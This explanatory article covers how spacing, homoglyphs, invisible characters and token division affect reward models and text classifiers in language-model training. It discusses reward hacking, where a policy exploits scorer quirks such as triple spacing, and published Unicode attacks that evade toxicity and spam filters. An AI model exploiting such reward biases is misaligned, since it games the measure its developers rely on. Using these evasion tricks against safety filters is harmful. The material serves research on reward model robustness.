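# Whitespace, Unicode and tokenization effects in learned reward models

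## What a reward model reads and how its score is used

A reward model is a neural network that takes a question and an answer and returns a score representing the answer's quality. Developers use these scores to train language models. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback because the reward model learned its scoring from people's choices between answers, though other AI systems now often make those choices instead.

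This works as long as the score reflects the answer's quality, but sometimes it reflects something else. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) found that the open reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B often scored an answer higher when extra spaces were added between its words. The model topped RewardBench 2, a public benchmark for reward models, when they tested it, and it still led a month later, according to *One Bias After Another* (2026).

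Replacing one space with three doesn't change the words or help the reader, but it can change a reward model's score. This is partly because the network receives the text as a sequence of token IDs, which extra spaces can alter.

### Tokens

Before a language model processes text, a fixed program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, usually word pieces or short runs of characters, and replaces each token with a number from a fixed vocabulary. The tokenizer of Qwen2.5, an open model family from Alibaba, turns the question "What's 2+2?" into the seven numbers 3838, 594, 220, 17, 10, 17 and 30, where 17 is the digit 2. The space has its own number here, 220, but a space is often the first character of the next word's token instead. Either way, it affects which numbers the model receives. Most reward models start as language models, so they take their input in the same form.

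With many vocabularies, the same string can be split into tokens in more than one way. Byte-pair encoding, the usual method for building vocabularies, merges short pieces into longer tokens and keeps the short pieces too. In Qwen2.5, for example, "The" is a single token, but "T" and "he" are also tokens and together decode to the same string (Dong and Qin, 2026, *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*). The tokenizer always returns the same sequence for a string, called the canonical tokenization. A language model generates one token at a time, so it can emit "T" and then "he", which is a non-canonical sequence. Models that work on single bytes or characters don't have this ambiguity.

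### Preference reward models, judges and verifiers

A preference reward model learns from pairs of answers to the same question, with a record of which one a person or an AI system chose. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) gives the usual formulation, which goes back to Bradley and Terry in 1952. If the model gives answer A the score r_A and answer B the score r_B, then

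P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Training adjusts the network so that this formula gives high probabilities to the answers people chose. Equal scores give 50%. When Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy had a language model rewrite answers to political questions with extra spacing, the average reward gap (the score of the altered answer minus the score of the original) was 0.91 in one round of their search. For triple spaces, it was 0.41 in the next round. Under the formula, a gap of 0.91 means that the reward model gives the altered answer a 71% chance of being the better one, and a gap of 0.41 means about 60%. These percentages are calculated from average gaps, and the gaps for single answers vary, so they don't measure the share of answers that scored higher with the extra spacing.

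Only the difference between scores enters the formula, so adding 5 to the score of every possible answer to a question leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Bias Substitution* that comparison data can therefore determine the reward only up to a constant for each question. A score of 12 means very little by itself, so the gap between the scores of two versions of an answer is much more informative.

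Developers usually make a reward model by taking a finished language model and training it further to output a number. The Skywork model, for example, started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a chat model from Meta. *Reward models inherit value biases from pretraining* traces differences between ten open reward models to the language models they were built from. The paper studies values rather than spacing, but it shows that a reward model can have preferences that its developers never put into the preference data.

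A judge model takes more steps to produce a score than a reward model does. OpenAI's alignment blog describes the reward model as a trained classifier and the judge as a fixed reasoning model with a rubric in its prompt. The judge writes a verdict in words, which ordinary code then converts into a reward. Ding's *Reward Loop*, part of the documentation of the training library verl, shows a typical version. The code inserts the question and the answer into a prompt template, has the judge generate a response, and tries to read the last paragraph of that response as a whole number. If that fails, the reward is zero. The example also samples the judge's words with some randomness, so two runs on an identical answer can produce different scores. This process doesn't resemble the Bradley-Terry formula, and the difference between two judge scores has no built-in translation into a probability.

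Verifiers check an answer against a reference solution, and many are a few lines of code. For school mathematics problems, Dong and Qin's verifier takes the last number in the answer, drops thousands separators and trailing zeros, and gives a score of 1 if the result equals the reference and 0 otherwise. Triple spaces between words in the explanation don't affect this check. But strict string comparison also rejects correct answers written in an unexpected form, so some developers use a language model as the verifier and give it the question, the reference and the answer. A model-based verifier has a tokenizer and learned habits, so it raises the same concerns as a judge.

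### From token numbers to text and back

The following small example traces a single answer through one round of training. It comes from Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* (2026), a guide to training models that use tools.

1. The policy, which is the language model in training, samples token numbers. For the answer "4." it emits 19, 13 and 151645, the last being a marker that closes its turn.
2. Software decodes the numbers into text. The marker drops out and the string "4." remains.
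3. A chat template wraps the question and the answer in role markers. This adds a lot. In the Qwen2.5 template the nine tokens of actual conversation come out as 40, the rest being a default system message, markers and line breaks.
4. The scorer's own tokenizer encodes the wrapped text.
5. The scorer returns its number, or in the case of a judge, words from which the software extracts one.
6. The trainer compares that number with the scores of other answers to the same question and updates the policy, so that the tokens of the better answers become more likely.

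Because the last step compares scores, small effects can matter. Dong and Qin sample eight answers per question and convert their scores into advantages, which measure each score relative to the others in its group. If all eight scores are equal, the policy gets no training signal from that group. If they differ only slightly, the policy learns from that difference, which in principle could come from a few spaces.

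Decoding the policy's output into text preserves its characters but not its token boundaries. Three spaces remain three spaces and a Cyrillic "е" remains Cyrillic, so the reward model receives both unless later software removes or replaces them. But if the policy produces "The" as "T" followed by "he", the decoded string is the same as if it had produced a single token, and the reward model's tokenizer encodes it the same way. The policy therefore cannot raise its score by splitting the same characters into different tokens. It could do so only if the developers passed its token IDs directly to the reward model, which requires the two models to share a vocabulary.

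Tool calls add another step where text can change before it is scored. When a policy calls a calculator or a search engine, the software parses the call into a data structure and later writes it out again as text. *No More Retokenization Drift* (2025) warns that this can change whitespace and formatting and even repair broken syntax that the policy wrote. The post is by the team behind Agent Lightning, a Microsoft Research framework for training agents, and appeared on the blog of vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. Dong and Qin constructed nine cases of rewriting a tool call, and the text changed in all nine. They also constructed six cases of re-applying a chat template, and the text changed in four. Because they picked the cases themselves, the counts show that the problem exists but don't measure how common it is. A scorer at the end of such a pipeline may be scoring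 whitespace that the policy never produced.

Separately from scoring, the trainer needs a token sequence to compute the policy update. If it kept only the text, it has to encode the text again, and it may then adjust the probabilities of tokens that the policy never sampled. In an example from the Agent Lightning team, the policy generates "HAVING" as "H" and "AVING", but the tokenizer later encodes it as "HAV" and "ING". The text and the reward are the same, but the update applies to different token IDs. The training systems in *ProRL Agent* (2026) and *Miles v0.1* (2026) avoid this by storing the sampled token IDs instead of re-encoding the text.

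Dong and Qin split about one token in 25 into two pieces while keeping the text and reward of every answer fixed. On a small Qwen model learning addition, this moved a single update 0.556 times as far as replacing the whole batch of answers would have. They then measured how often ordinary decoding and re-encoding changes the tokens, using 2,048 sampled answers for each of twelve combinations of model and task. At most 5.2% of answers and 0.08% of tokens changed, and that token rate is far below the one in the splitting experiment. When they trained to the end with a tenth of the tokens split, the run on the original tokens finished ahead in 14 of 18 pairs, with an average advantage of 1.6 percentage points of accuracy (95% interval −1.2 to 3.8). The division into tokens can therefore disturb learning even when it doesn't affect the reward, though the harm is probably small at the rates found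 for ordinary decoding and re-encoding.

### Reward hacking and the KL penalty

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a shift of probability towards outputs that score well but are worse by the standard the developers intended. Lamparth and colleagues produced a case with the same Skywork reward model by subtracting a penalty for length from its score. The policy's answers got shorter, as intended, but the policy also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. A scorer that rewards triple spaces becomes a case of reward hacking only if a policy starts writing them and collects the reward.

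One standard brake is the KL penalty, short for Kullback-Leibler, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. The trainer subtracts from the reward a charge for drifting away from the output probabilities of the starting model, and a constant β sets the price. Lamparth and colleagues give the policy that would be optimal under this bargain:

new probability of an answer ∝ starting probability × e^(reward / β).

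If two versions of an answer differ in reward by some gap, optimal training therefore multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring version over the other by e^(gap / β). A constant added to every score cancels out, as it did in the Bradley-Terry formula. The scale does not cancel, since doubling all the rewards has the same effect as halving β, so a gap of 0.41 can't be called large or small without knowing β. The starting probability also matters. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy caution that a policy may never learn some of the biases they found, because the text involved is so unlike what the starting model would write.

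### Three kinds of change

The words "a change the reader can barely see" cover edits that behave quite differently on the way to the scorer.

| Change | Example | What a reader notices | Does the string change? | Does it reach a scorer that receives text? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible width | Two or three spaces between words, extra blank lines | Odd gaps, same words | Yes | Yes, unless software removes it |
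| Invisible or look-alike characters | A zero-width character inside a word; a Cyrillic "е" for a Latin "e" | Usually nothing | Yes | Yes, unless software removes it |
| Token division | "T" and "he" in place of "The" | Nothing at all | No | No |

Unicode, the standard that assigns every character a code, includes many zero-width characters and homoglyphs. A zero-width character takes up no space on the screen, and a homoglyph looks like another character but has a different code. A non-breaking space is a borderline case, but it belongs with the homoglyphs because it looks like an ordinary space, is just as wide, and has its own code.

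Evidence about one kind of effect does not apply to another without further argument. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy's spacing result is about visible width, so it does not show how the Skywork model would score an answer full of Cyrillic letters. Dong and Qin held every reward fixed by design, so their numbers describe the update rather than any reward model's sensitivity.

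## How an invisible change alters the tokens, and how language models and classifiers react

How much a spacing or character change affects a scorer depends first on its tokenizer. Some tokenizers drop extra spaces, so the network never receives them. Others split a single uncommon letter into several unusual tokens.

### How a tokenizer works, step by step

Computers store text as bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255. UTF-8, the most common encoding of Unicode, writes each character as one to four bytes. A Latin "a" takes one byte, a Cyrillic "а" and a no-break space take two each, and a zero-width space takes three. The tokenizers of most current language models work on these bytes.

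The first step, normalization, cleans up the text, for example by lowercasing it, stripping accents or applying a standard Unicode form. Hugging Face's *Components*, a documentation page for a widely used tokenizer library, lists this step as optional. If a tokenizer skips it, odd characters go through unchanged.

Next the tokenizer cuts the text into pieces called pre-tokens, usually with a regular expression, a pattern that software matches against text. As *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) describes it, the software starts at the beginning, cuts off the longest stretch that fits the pattern, and does the same with the rest. The usual patterns stop a token from spanning several words and attach the space between two words to the second word. In "how are you", the last piece is " you" with its leading space.

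The third step turns each piece into bytes. According to *TokEval* (2026), a suite for evaluating tokenizers, the software writes each byte as a printable stand-in character. This is why a space often appears as "Ġ" in tokenizer output.

The fourth step merges bytes into tokens within each piece. Byte-pair encoding learns its merges by starting from single bytes and repeatedly joining the most frequent neighboring pair into a new token (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *Broken Tokens?*). To encode new text, the tokenizer applies the learned merges in the same order. Suppose the list contains "a" + "t", then "c" + "at", then space + "cat". The four bytes of " cat" become one token after three merges. With a Cyrillic "а" in the middle, none of these merges applies, because each depends on the Latin "a", so the word stays as five bytes. A real list has tens of thousands of merges and would probably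 join some of these bytes, but it is unlikely to produce a single token for a word in mixed alphabets.

Merges cannot cross the cuts made in the second step. In most tokenizers, "New York" therefore can't be a single token, however often it occurs (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025, *TokSuite*).

Finally, the tokenizer looks up the number of each token. Byte-level tokenizers always find one, because their vocabularies include all 256 byte values, and Hugging Face's *Normalizers* notes that this removes the need for a special "unknown" token. Some other tokenizers still use an unknown token for many different characters, so the network can't tell those characters apart. Falling back to bytes preserves the exact character, but may give the network a sequence of tokens that was rare in its training data.

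### One sentence in four versions

*Normalization and pre-tokenization*, a chapter of Hugging Face's online course, shows how three tokenizers split "Hello, how are  you?" with two spaces before "you". The tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) produces seven pieces, one of them a lone space. In the table below, only the two-space row comes from printed output. The other rows follow from GPT-2's splitting rule and the UTF-8 encoding. ␣ stands for an ordinary space.

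| Version | Pieces after cutting | Pieces | Bytes | Difference from normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Hello / , / ␣how / ␣are / ␣you / ? | 6 | 19 | |
| Two spaces before "you" | Hello / , / ␣how / ␣are / ␣ / ␣you / ? | 7 | 20 | One piece added |
| No-break space before "you" | Hello / , / ␣how / ␣are / no-break space / you / ? | 7 | 20 | One piece added, and "you" loses its leading space |
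| Cyrillic "о" in "you" | Hello / , / ␣how / ␣are / ␣yоu / ? | 6 | 20 | One piece replaced |

Each piece can become one token or several. Common words usually have their own token, so the piece and token counts should be about the same for most of the table. The exception is the homoglyph row, where the piece count hasn't changed but the merges can no longer produce the usual token for " you", so the word will probably break into several tokens.

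The two-space version leaves the word tokens unchanged because common cutting rules split off the last space in a run and attach it to the next word. *Boundless Byte Pair Encoding* (2025) gives an example with four spaces between "Hello" and "world", which the rule divides into three spaces and one. Under a rule like this, tripling the spaces between words, as Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy did with the Skywork reward model, keeps the word tokens and adds at least one whitespace token per gap, or at least 99 tokens in a 100-word paragraph.

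Program code is full of long runs of spaces, and the vocabulary described in *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022) has a separate token for every run of up to 24 spaces. A triple-spaced essay therefore contains tokens that probably appeared often in the code a network was trained on, but that seldom appear in essays.

The effect of a no-break space depends on the tokenizer. GPT-2's rule isolates it. Llama 3's rule, as *Tokenization is Sensitive to Language Variation* (2025) describes it, lets a word keep one leading character that isn't a letter, so the no-break space would stay attached to "you" and the merges would apply to an unfamiliar combination.

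The other two tokenizers in Hugging Face's example belong to BERT and T5, two older Google models, and both drop the second space. A reward model with either tokenizer would score the single-spaced and double-spaced versions the same, because it would receive the same tokens for both.

### Other invisible characters, and rarely trained tokens

*Bad Characters* (Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues, 2021) describes two other classes of Unicode change besides zero-width characters and homoglyphs, called reorderings and deletions. Reorderings use control characters that exist so that Hebrew or Arabic can appear alongside left-to-right text. These can make a screen show letters in a different order from the stored one. Deletions use characters such as the backspace, which removes its neighbor from the display while both remain in the stored text. The tokenizer works on the stored text in both cases,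 so the network receives different text from what the reader sees. The display also depends on the font. A character that is blank in one font may appear as a box or a code in another, and two letters that match in one font may differ in another.

How a network handles these characters depends partly on how often they appeared in its training data. Each token number selects a vector, a learned list of numbers that represents the token inside the network. Training adjusts that vector mainly when the token occurs in the data, so the vectors of rare tokens change little. Boucher and colleagues expected a word with a homoglyph to receive a "less-common, and likely lower-performing" vector, or the vector for unknown tokens if the vocabulary has no match. They also expected an invisible character inside a word to split it into shorter ones. They offered this as an explanation of why the attacks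 work, but they measured the models' outputs, not the vectors.

TokSuite tests the tokenizer's effect more directly. Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 language models of about one billion parameters with the same architecture, data sources and starting values, but gave each a different existing tokenizer. They then tested the models on roughly 5,000 questions in five languages, many with realistic alterations such as typing errors or a Cyrillic "а" in place of a Latin one. Unicode formatting, such as letters enclosed in circles, caused problems with every tokenizer. Overall, two tokenizers were substantially more robust than the standard ones: ByT5, which works on single bytes and has a vocabulary of only 259 tokens, and TokenMonster, which looks ahead and revises its choices. With a byte-level tokenizer, a homoglyph still changes the input, but only the bytes of that one character, so the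 rest of the word is tokenized as before.

### When only the division into tokens changes

A homoglyph changes both the characters and the token boundaries, so it is hard to tell which change a model is reacting to. Experiments with non-canonical tokenization keep the string fixed and change only how it is split into tokens, so they measure how much a model depends on the usual split.

In *Where is the signal in tokenization space?*, Geh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) count 52 ways to divide the word "Tokens" using Llama 2's vocabulary, and more than 10^267 ways to divide their paper's abstract. Llama 2 puts almost all the probability for "Tokens" on the canonical version, "Tok" + "ens". But for " tongueless", Google's Gemma model gives 52% probability to " tongue" + "less" and 47% to the canonical " tong" + "uel" + "ess". Geh and colleagues also found that longer generated text is more likely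 to contain a non-canonical stretch, mostly in code and in languages other than English.

Zheng and colleagues tested whether language models still perform well when a prompt is split into tokens in an unfamiliar way. They ran three instruction-tuned models, which are trained on examples of requests and good responses, on 20 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They randomly split the canonical tokens into smaller ones in one condition and split the whole prompt into single characters in the other. Qwen2.5-7B, the most robust of the three models, kept 93.4% of its normal performance with random splitting and 90.8% with single characters.

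Their benchmarks were in English. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, tested similar conditions in 27 languages on six tasks and got worse results. The table converts their reported losses into the share of performance each model kept.

| Study | Model | Kept under random division | Kept at character level |
|---|---|---|---|
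| Zheng and colleagues, 20 benchmarks | Qwen2.5-7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| | OLMo-2-7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |
| Ghosh and Jyothi, 27 languages | Gemma-3-12B | 90.1% | 79.1% |
| | Qwen3-8B | 88.6% | 83.9% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 76.2% | 59.0% |

Llama-3.1-8B appears in both studies and did much worse in the second. The benchmarks and the method of random sampling also differed, so we can't be certain that language explains the whole gap. But within their own data, Ghosh and Jyothi also found that performance fell more in languages whose words the tokenizer already breaks into many pieces, and comparatively little in English.

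The percentages in the table overstate how much performance the weaker models kept, because many of the benchmarks are multiple choice, where guessing alone earns some points. On the harder half of ARC, a set of mostly four-option science questions, OLMo-2's score fell from 77.0% to 32.4% at the character level. In the table, this appears as 42% of its performance kept, but random guessing would have scored about 25%, so the model lost most of its real ability on those questions.

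The position of token boundaries contributes to these losses, apart from the extra tokens that a finer division produces. Ghosh and Jyothi tested this on one task by using only alternative divisions within 5% of the canonical length, and most of the gap remained. Larger models were somewhat less affected. On a multilingual reading task, random division caused a loss of 14.6% for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 and 10.8% for the 14-billion-parameter version.

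Splitting text into tokens in an unfamiliar way can also improve a model's accuracy. When Zheng and colleagues split text into single characters for Llama-3.1-8B, its accuracy at counting letters in a string rose from 66.5% to 73.5%. When they grouped the digits of large numbers in threes from the right instead of the left, as people do with commas, its accuracy at addition and subtraction rose from 36.5% to 70.2%.

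Ghosh and Jyothi then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on English science questions, each split into tokens in many different ways. Its accuracy in the random condition, averaged across languages, rose from 71.8% to 74.8%, but its accuracy on canonical text also rose, from 78.3% to 81.8%. The relative loss between the two conditions was 8.5% before fine-tuning and 8.6% after. The model got better at the questions without becoming much less sensitive to how the tokenizer divides them, although Ghosh and Jyothi present the fine-tuning as an effective remedy.

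### Understanding a text and scoring it

The 93 percent figure is less reassuring about reward models than it looks, because the benchmark only measures whether a model still picks the right option or writes the right answer. A model can do that while treating the altered text as different from the original.

Zheng and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B could usually identify correctly spelled words split into non-canonical tokens, but could barely tell such words from misspelled ones. When asked to repeat the words and fix any typos, the instruction-tuned version got 92.0% right. When shown one of these words alongside a misspelled word and asked which was misspelled, it was right 55.8% of the time, where guessing gives 50%.

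The model without instruction tuning had nearly the same results on both tests, but it wrote very differently. When given a prompt split into single characters, it copied the errors it seemed to detect and produced strings like "haviin", while instruction-tuned models wrote normal prose. Zheng and colleagues traced the difference to training on conversations with a clear marker between the request and the response. A small model they trained this way scored 0.786 on a measure of correct spelling, compared with 0.07 without the markers. Their explanation is that such a model learns to respond fluently however badly the user writes.

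This tolerance may not carry over to reward models. In these experiments, the odd tokens were in the prompt, and the model had learned to answer well regardless of the prompt's style. A reward model scores the answer itself, so if it treats an unusual token sequence as a sign of sloppy spelling, it may lower the score even though it recognizes every word. This is an inference from how chat models behave, since Zheng and colleagues tested no reward models.

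The form of the output matters as well. Ghosh and Jyothi took the network's internal vector at the last token of a sentence and used it to find the sentence's translation among many candidates. With the text unchanged, a non-canonical division lowered the success rate for all three of their models, so the vector itself had moved. Many preference reward models compute their score from this same last vector, as a weighted sum of its entries:

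score = w · h, so change in score = w · (change in h),

where h is the vector and w holds the learned weights. Nearly any movement of h changes the score by some amount. A multiple-choice answer changes only if the movement is large enough to put another option on top.

Suppose a model chooses between two options, and an alteration lowers its probability for the right one from 95% to 80%. The model still picks the right option, so the benchmark records no change. But the log-odds of that option have fallen by about 1.6. Reward gaps in the Bradley-Terry formula are on the same log-odds scale, and the average spacing effects in the Skywork model were smaller than 1.6, so a benchmark could easily miss effects of their size.

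### Text classifiers

Text classifiers are more like reward models than chatbots are, because they also read a text and return a number. Software then compares that number with a threshold to decide, for example, whether a message is spam. Researchers have tested classifiers with altered text for much longer. When these studies change spacing, most of them either put a space inside a word or remove the spaces between words. Both changes damage the words themselves, so the results reveal little about the effect of extra spaces between intact words.

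*All You Need is "Love"* (Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues, 2018) rebuilt seven hate-speech detectors from earlier papers. Five of them treated each word as a unit and mapped any word outside their vocabulary to a single unknown token. The other two used short sequences of characters. The paper measured each detector's performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of hateful comments it catches with the share of its flags that are correct, and has a maximum of 1.

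Inserting a space into each content word left the two character-based detectors at 0.75 but lowered the five word-based ones from between 0.43 and 0.76 to between 0.04 and 0.43. Removing all spaces turned each comment into one long unknown word, and the word-based detectors fell to 0.01 or lower. The character-based detectors fell to 0.54 and 0.56, perhaps because they had relied on how words begin and end. For the word-based detectors, training on altered examples recovered much of the loss from inserted spaces but almost none of the loss from removed ones.

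One of the detectors seemed unusually good at recognizing comments that were offensive but not hateful, classifying 89% of them correctly. Gröndahl and colleagues found that more than 40% of the words per sentence in that test were outside the model's small vocabulary, and that the model had learned to associate the unknown token with harmless text. The good result was therefore an accident of the vocabulary's size. A reward model could similarly learn to raise or lower its score in response to a token that has no meaning of its own.

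These detectors are now obsolete, and the subword tokenizers of later models removed the worst of the problem because an unfamiliar word no longer has to become one unknown token. Boucher and colleagues showed in 2021 that the newer models had other weaknesses. They attacked eight systems for translation, toxicity detection and other tasks, making up to five invisible changes to each text in most experiments. Three of their four classes of change degraded IBM's toxicity classifier by up to 75%. In one example, its toxicity rating fell from 96.8% to 8.2%, although the sentence looked the same to a reader. A Facebook model that judges whether one sentence follows from another lost much of its accuracy after a single change.

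Those figures come from attacks in which a search procedure repeatedly queried the model and kept the most damaging alterations, so randomly placed characters would probably do less damage. The fourth class, invisible characters, had no effect on three of the models, including IBM's. Boucher and colleagues suspected that the training data for those models had included such characters or, more likely in IBM's case, that the tokenizer ignored them.

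Measurements in *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* partly support the second explanation. Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026) tested open spam detectors and phone apps on altered spam messages. They first checked which alterations survive delivery to real phones, using ten messages per type and route. Invisible characters and homoglyphs survived, but reorderings did not. The table gives accuracy on the spam messages for five of the systems.

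| Detector | Unaltered | Space inside words | Invisible characters | Homoglyphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| maria_roberta (open model) | 99.7% | 58.7% | 17.6% | 17.6% |
| maria_distilbert (open model) | 97.7% | 65.8% | 91.3% | 31.9% |
| mrm8488_bert (open model) | 78.3% | 81.1% | 55.6% | 70.9% |
| Mezo (Android app) | 89.6% | 47.3% | 42.6% | 41.2% |
| SMS Shield (iPhone app) | 78.5% | 51.4% | 45.2% | 42.7% |

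Invisible characters severely degraded the first model, which is based on RoBERTa, but barely affected the second, which is based on DistilBERT. RoBERTa has a byte-level tokenizer like GPT-2's and keeps every character, while DistilBERT uses BERT's tokenizer, which discards many invisible characters during clean-up. This difference fits the two results, but mrm8488_bert is also a BERT model and lost 23 points, so the tokenizer can't fully explain them. Homoglyphs got through the clean-up and hurt both of the first two models badly.

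The exact size of RoBERTa's drop in accuracy is doubtful. Its starting accuracy was 99.7% on a sample from the test set, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's main test, where the same model caught only 68.2% of spam on that set. The drop is large from either starting point. Spaces inside words slightly improved the accuracy of the detector in the third row, so an alteration can push a classifier's output in either direction.

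Salman and colleagues also trained their own BERT detector on a large and fairly recent collection of messages. Spaces inside words lowered its score only from 99.0% to 94.1%, but homoglyphs lowered it to 41.3%. Adding altered messages to the training data made the detector robust to similar changes, but a large gap remained for homoglyphs when the training data left them out.

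## Spacing and Unicode effects measured in preference reward models

Researchers have tested reward models with altered text far less often than they have tested spam filters, and most of the evidence comes from two papers. Wang and colleagues found that a leading reward model often gives triple-spaced answers higher scores. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) found that spaces around punctuation barely affect ten reward models, though homoglyphs do serious damage. The spacing results seem to conflict mainly because the two teams altered different answers.

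### Searching for biases with paired answers

Wang and colleagues wanted to find a reward model's biases before anyone trained a policy on its scores. They start from pairs of answers to the same question. The two answers are as alike as possible, except that one has a particular attribute, such as bold text or triple spaces. The reward model's bias strength for attribute A is the average reward gap:

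R(A) = average of (score of the answer with A − score of the answer without A).

A reward model should give higher scores to attributes that make answers better, so a positive R(A) isn't a fault by itself. The definition of a bias therefore also depends on which answer is better. Asking people would have been expensive, so the team used Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, as a judge. The judge's win rate J(A) is the share of pairs in which it picks the answer with the attribute, with ties counting as half. An attribute is a bias if R(A) is above 0 and J(A) is below 0.5.

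How much this stand-in matters depends on the attribute. One bias on the final list is suggesting a mental health professional to someone who believes in a conspiracy theory. People could reasonably disagree about whether that makes an answer worse, but few would prefer triple spaces.

The search covered 20 topics, including workplace emails, medical advice and opinions on political figures. Language models wrote questions for each topic, and six other models, from 1 to 72 billion parameters, answered them. Another model then received several answers to a question along with their rewards, and proposed attributes that might explain why the rewards differed. The team reversed the rewards, so the highest-scoring answers appeared to score lowest. This primed the model to look for faults in the answers that the reward model favored.

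Each topic began with 64 candidate attributes. In every round, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini rewrote sampled answers to add an attribute while changing as little else as possible, and the reward model and the judge compared the two versions. The software kept the candidates that best combined a high reward gap with a low judge win rate. A language model then wrote four variations of each one for the next round.

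A language model that rewrites an answer may change more than it should. For the final checks, the team added two more rewriters, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, since three models from different companies are less likely to make the same unwanted edit. They also checked the surviving candidates by hand and removed near-duplicates and attributes that people wouldn't mind. They ran the last test on seventeen candidates from seven topics, with questions that the search had never used. Ten passed, meaning that both the higher reward and the judge's dislike were statistically significant.

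### From a typo to triple spaces

The search found triple spacing by accident, in the topic of political opinions. One sampled answer contained a typo, so spelling errors became a candidate attribute, which the search then refined into triple spacing.

| Round | Attribute | Average reward gap | Judge win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor spelling or typing errors | −0.40 | 6% |
| 1 | Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0% |
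| 2 | Extra spacing between words | 0.91 | 22% |
| 3 | Triple spaces between words | 0.41 | 3% |

The reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, correctly gave lower scores to answers with typos or doubled words. These attributes were probably kept because the judge almost always rejected answers that had them, and a low win rate counts in a candidate's favor even when its reward gap is negative. The gap became positive with extra spacing.

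The search needed these intermediate steps because none of the original answers had triple spaces, so a model looking for patterns in those answers could not have proposed triple spaces directly.

The two positive gaps in the table come from batches of 32 questions and one rewriter. On the unseen test questions, the effect of triple spaces was larger and held for all three rewriters. The last column below shows the result of the Bradley-Terry formula for each average gap.

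| Rewriter | Average reward gap (95% interval) | Judge win rate | Probability that the spaced answer is better, according to the reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 1.27 ± 0.30 | 2% | 78% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.20 ± 0.29 | 2% | 77% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.00 ± 0.52 | 2% | 73% |

At the average gap, the reward model gives the triple-spaced answer about a 75% chance of being better, but the judge picked it in about 2% of pairs, the lowest win rate of the 17 candidates.

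Unwanted edits by the rewriters are an unlikely explanation. In the examples that Wang and colleagues print, both versions have the same words. The distribution of reward gaps was also almost identical for the three rewriters. When the task was instead to add a claim that the assistant continuously learns, which requires new wording, the distributions from GPT-5 mini and Grok differed significantly. Inserting the spaces with a few lines of code would have been a cleaner test, because it would have changed nothing else.

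Some other biases were larger. Suggesting that the user see a mental health professional raised scores by 2.46 to 3.20, depending on the rewriter. Ending a programming answer with "Hope this helps!" raised scores by only 0.88 to 0.96. Triple spaces in the political topic raised scores slightly more than "Hope this helps!" did, even though they make the answer harder to read.

### The effect reverses in some topics

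Wang and colleagues then measured the effect of triple spaces in all 20 topics, with a sample of 240 per topic. The ± figures are presumably 95% intervals, as in their main results.

| Topic of the question | Average reward gap from triple spaces |
|---|---|
| Affirming a conspiracy theory | 2.37 ± 0.24 |
| The model's consciousness and identity | 2.31 ± 0.22 |
| Odd but harmless requests | 1.43 ± 0.31 |
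| Opinions on political events or figures | 1.39 ± 0.31 |
| Opinions on a moral dilemma | 1.30 ± 0.37 |
| Ideas for TikTok videos | 1.21 ± 0.39 |
| Medical advice | 1.09 ± 0.31 |
| Short creative writing | 0.82 ± 0.29 |
| Help with common unethical behavior | 0.59 ± 0.24 |
| Plausible but made-up events | 0.53 ± 0.22 |
| Opinions on a misconception the user believes | 0.41 ± 0.31 |
| How-to guides for everyday tasks | 0.25 ± 0.31 |
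| Emotional support | 0.20 ± 0.45 |
| Interpreting a dream | −0.67 ± 0.37 |
| Critique of the user's writing | −0.97 ± 0.27 |
| Simple web pages | −1.21 ± 0.22 |
| High school mathematics | −1.42 ± 0.24 |
| Python debugging | −2.20 ± 0.25 |
| Short explanations of a scientific concept | −2.34 ± 0.37 |
| Workplace emails | −3.68 ± 0.43 |

Triple spaces clearly raised the average score in 11 topics and clearly lowered it in seven. In the other two, the effect was too close to zero to determine its direction. The largest effect was a penalty for triple-spaced emails, with a gap of −3.68. Under the reward model, a gap of that size means the triple-spaced email has only about a 2% chance of being better than the normal one.

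The plain average of the 20 figures is 0.07, so an audit that pooled all the topics would have found almost no effect, even though the spacing moved the average score by more than a full point in most topics.

Wang and colleagues describe the pattern as a bias that usually appears when a conversational question calls for pure text. That description fits the penalties for code, web pages and mathematics, but not the two largest penalties, which were for emails and scientific explanations, also mostly prose. So far there is no simple rule for predicting whether this model will raise or lower the score of a triple-spaced answer.

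The table also shows that the search can miss biases. Triple spacing made the final list only for the political topic, but the reward gap was clearly positive in ten others and larger in three of them. A search like this can show that a bias exists, but finding none is weak evidence that a reward model is free of bias. The team's tests of the first stage also suggest this, since it was much better at proposing attributes that some of the sampled answers already had.

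It is also unclear how common the spacing effect is. Wang and colleagues tested only the Skywork-V2 family because judge calls were expensive, and their spacing figures are for one model. *One Bias After Another* compares Skywork reward models that share a training pipeline but started from different language models. Repeating this comparison with triple spaces would help separate the influence of the preference data from that of the underlying language model and its tokenizer.

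### Punctuation spaces and homoglyphs in ten models

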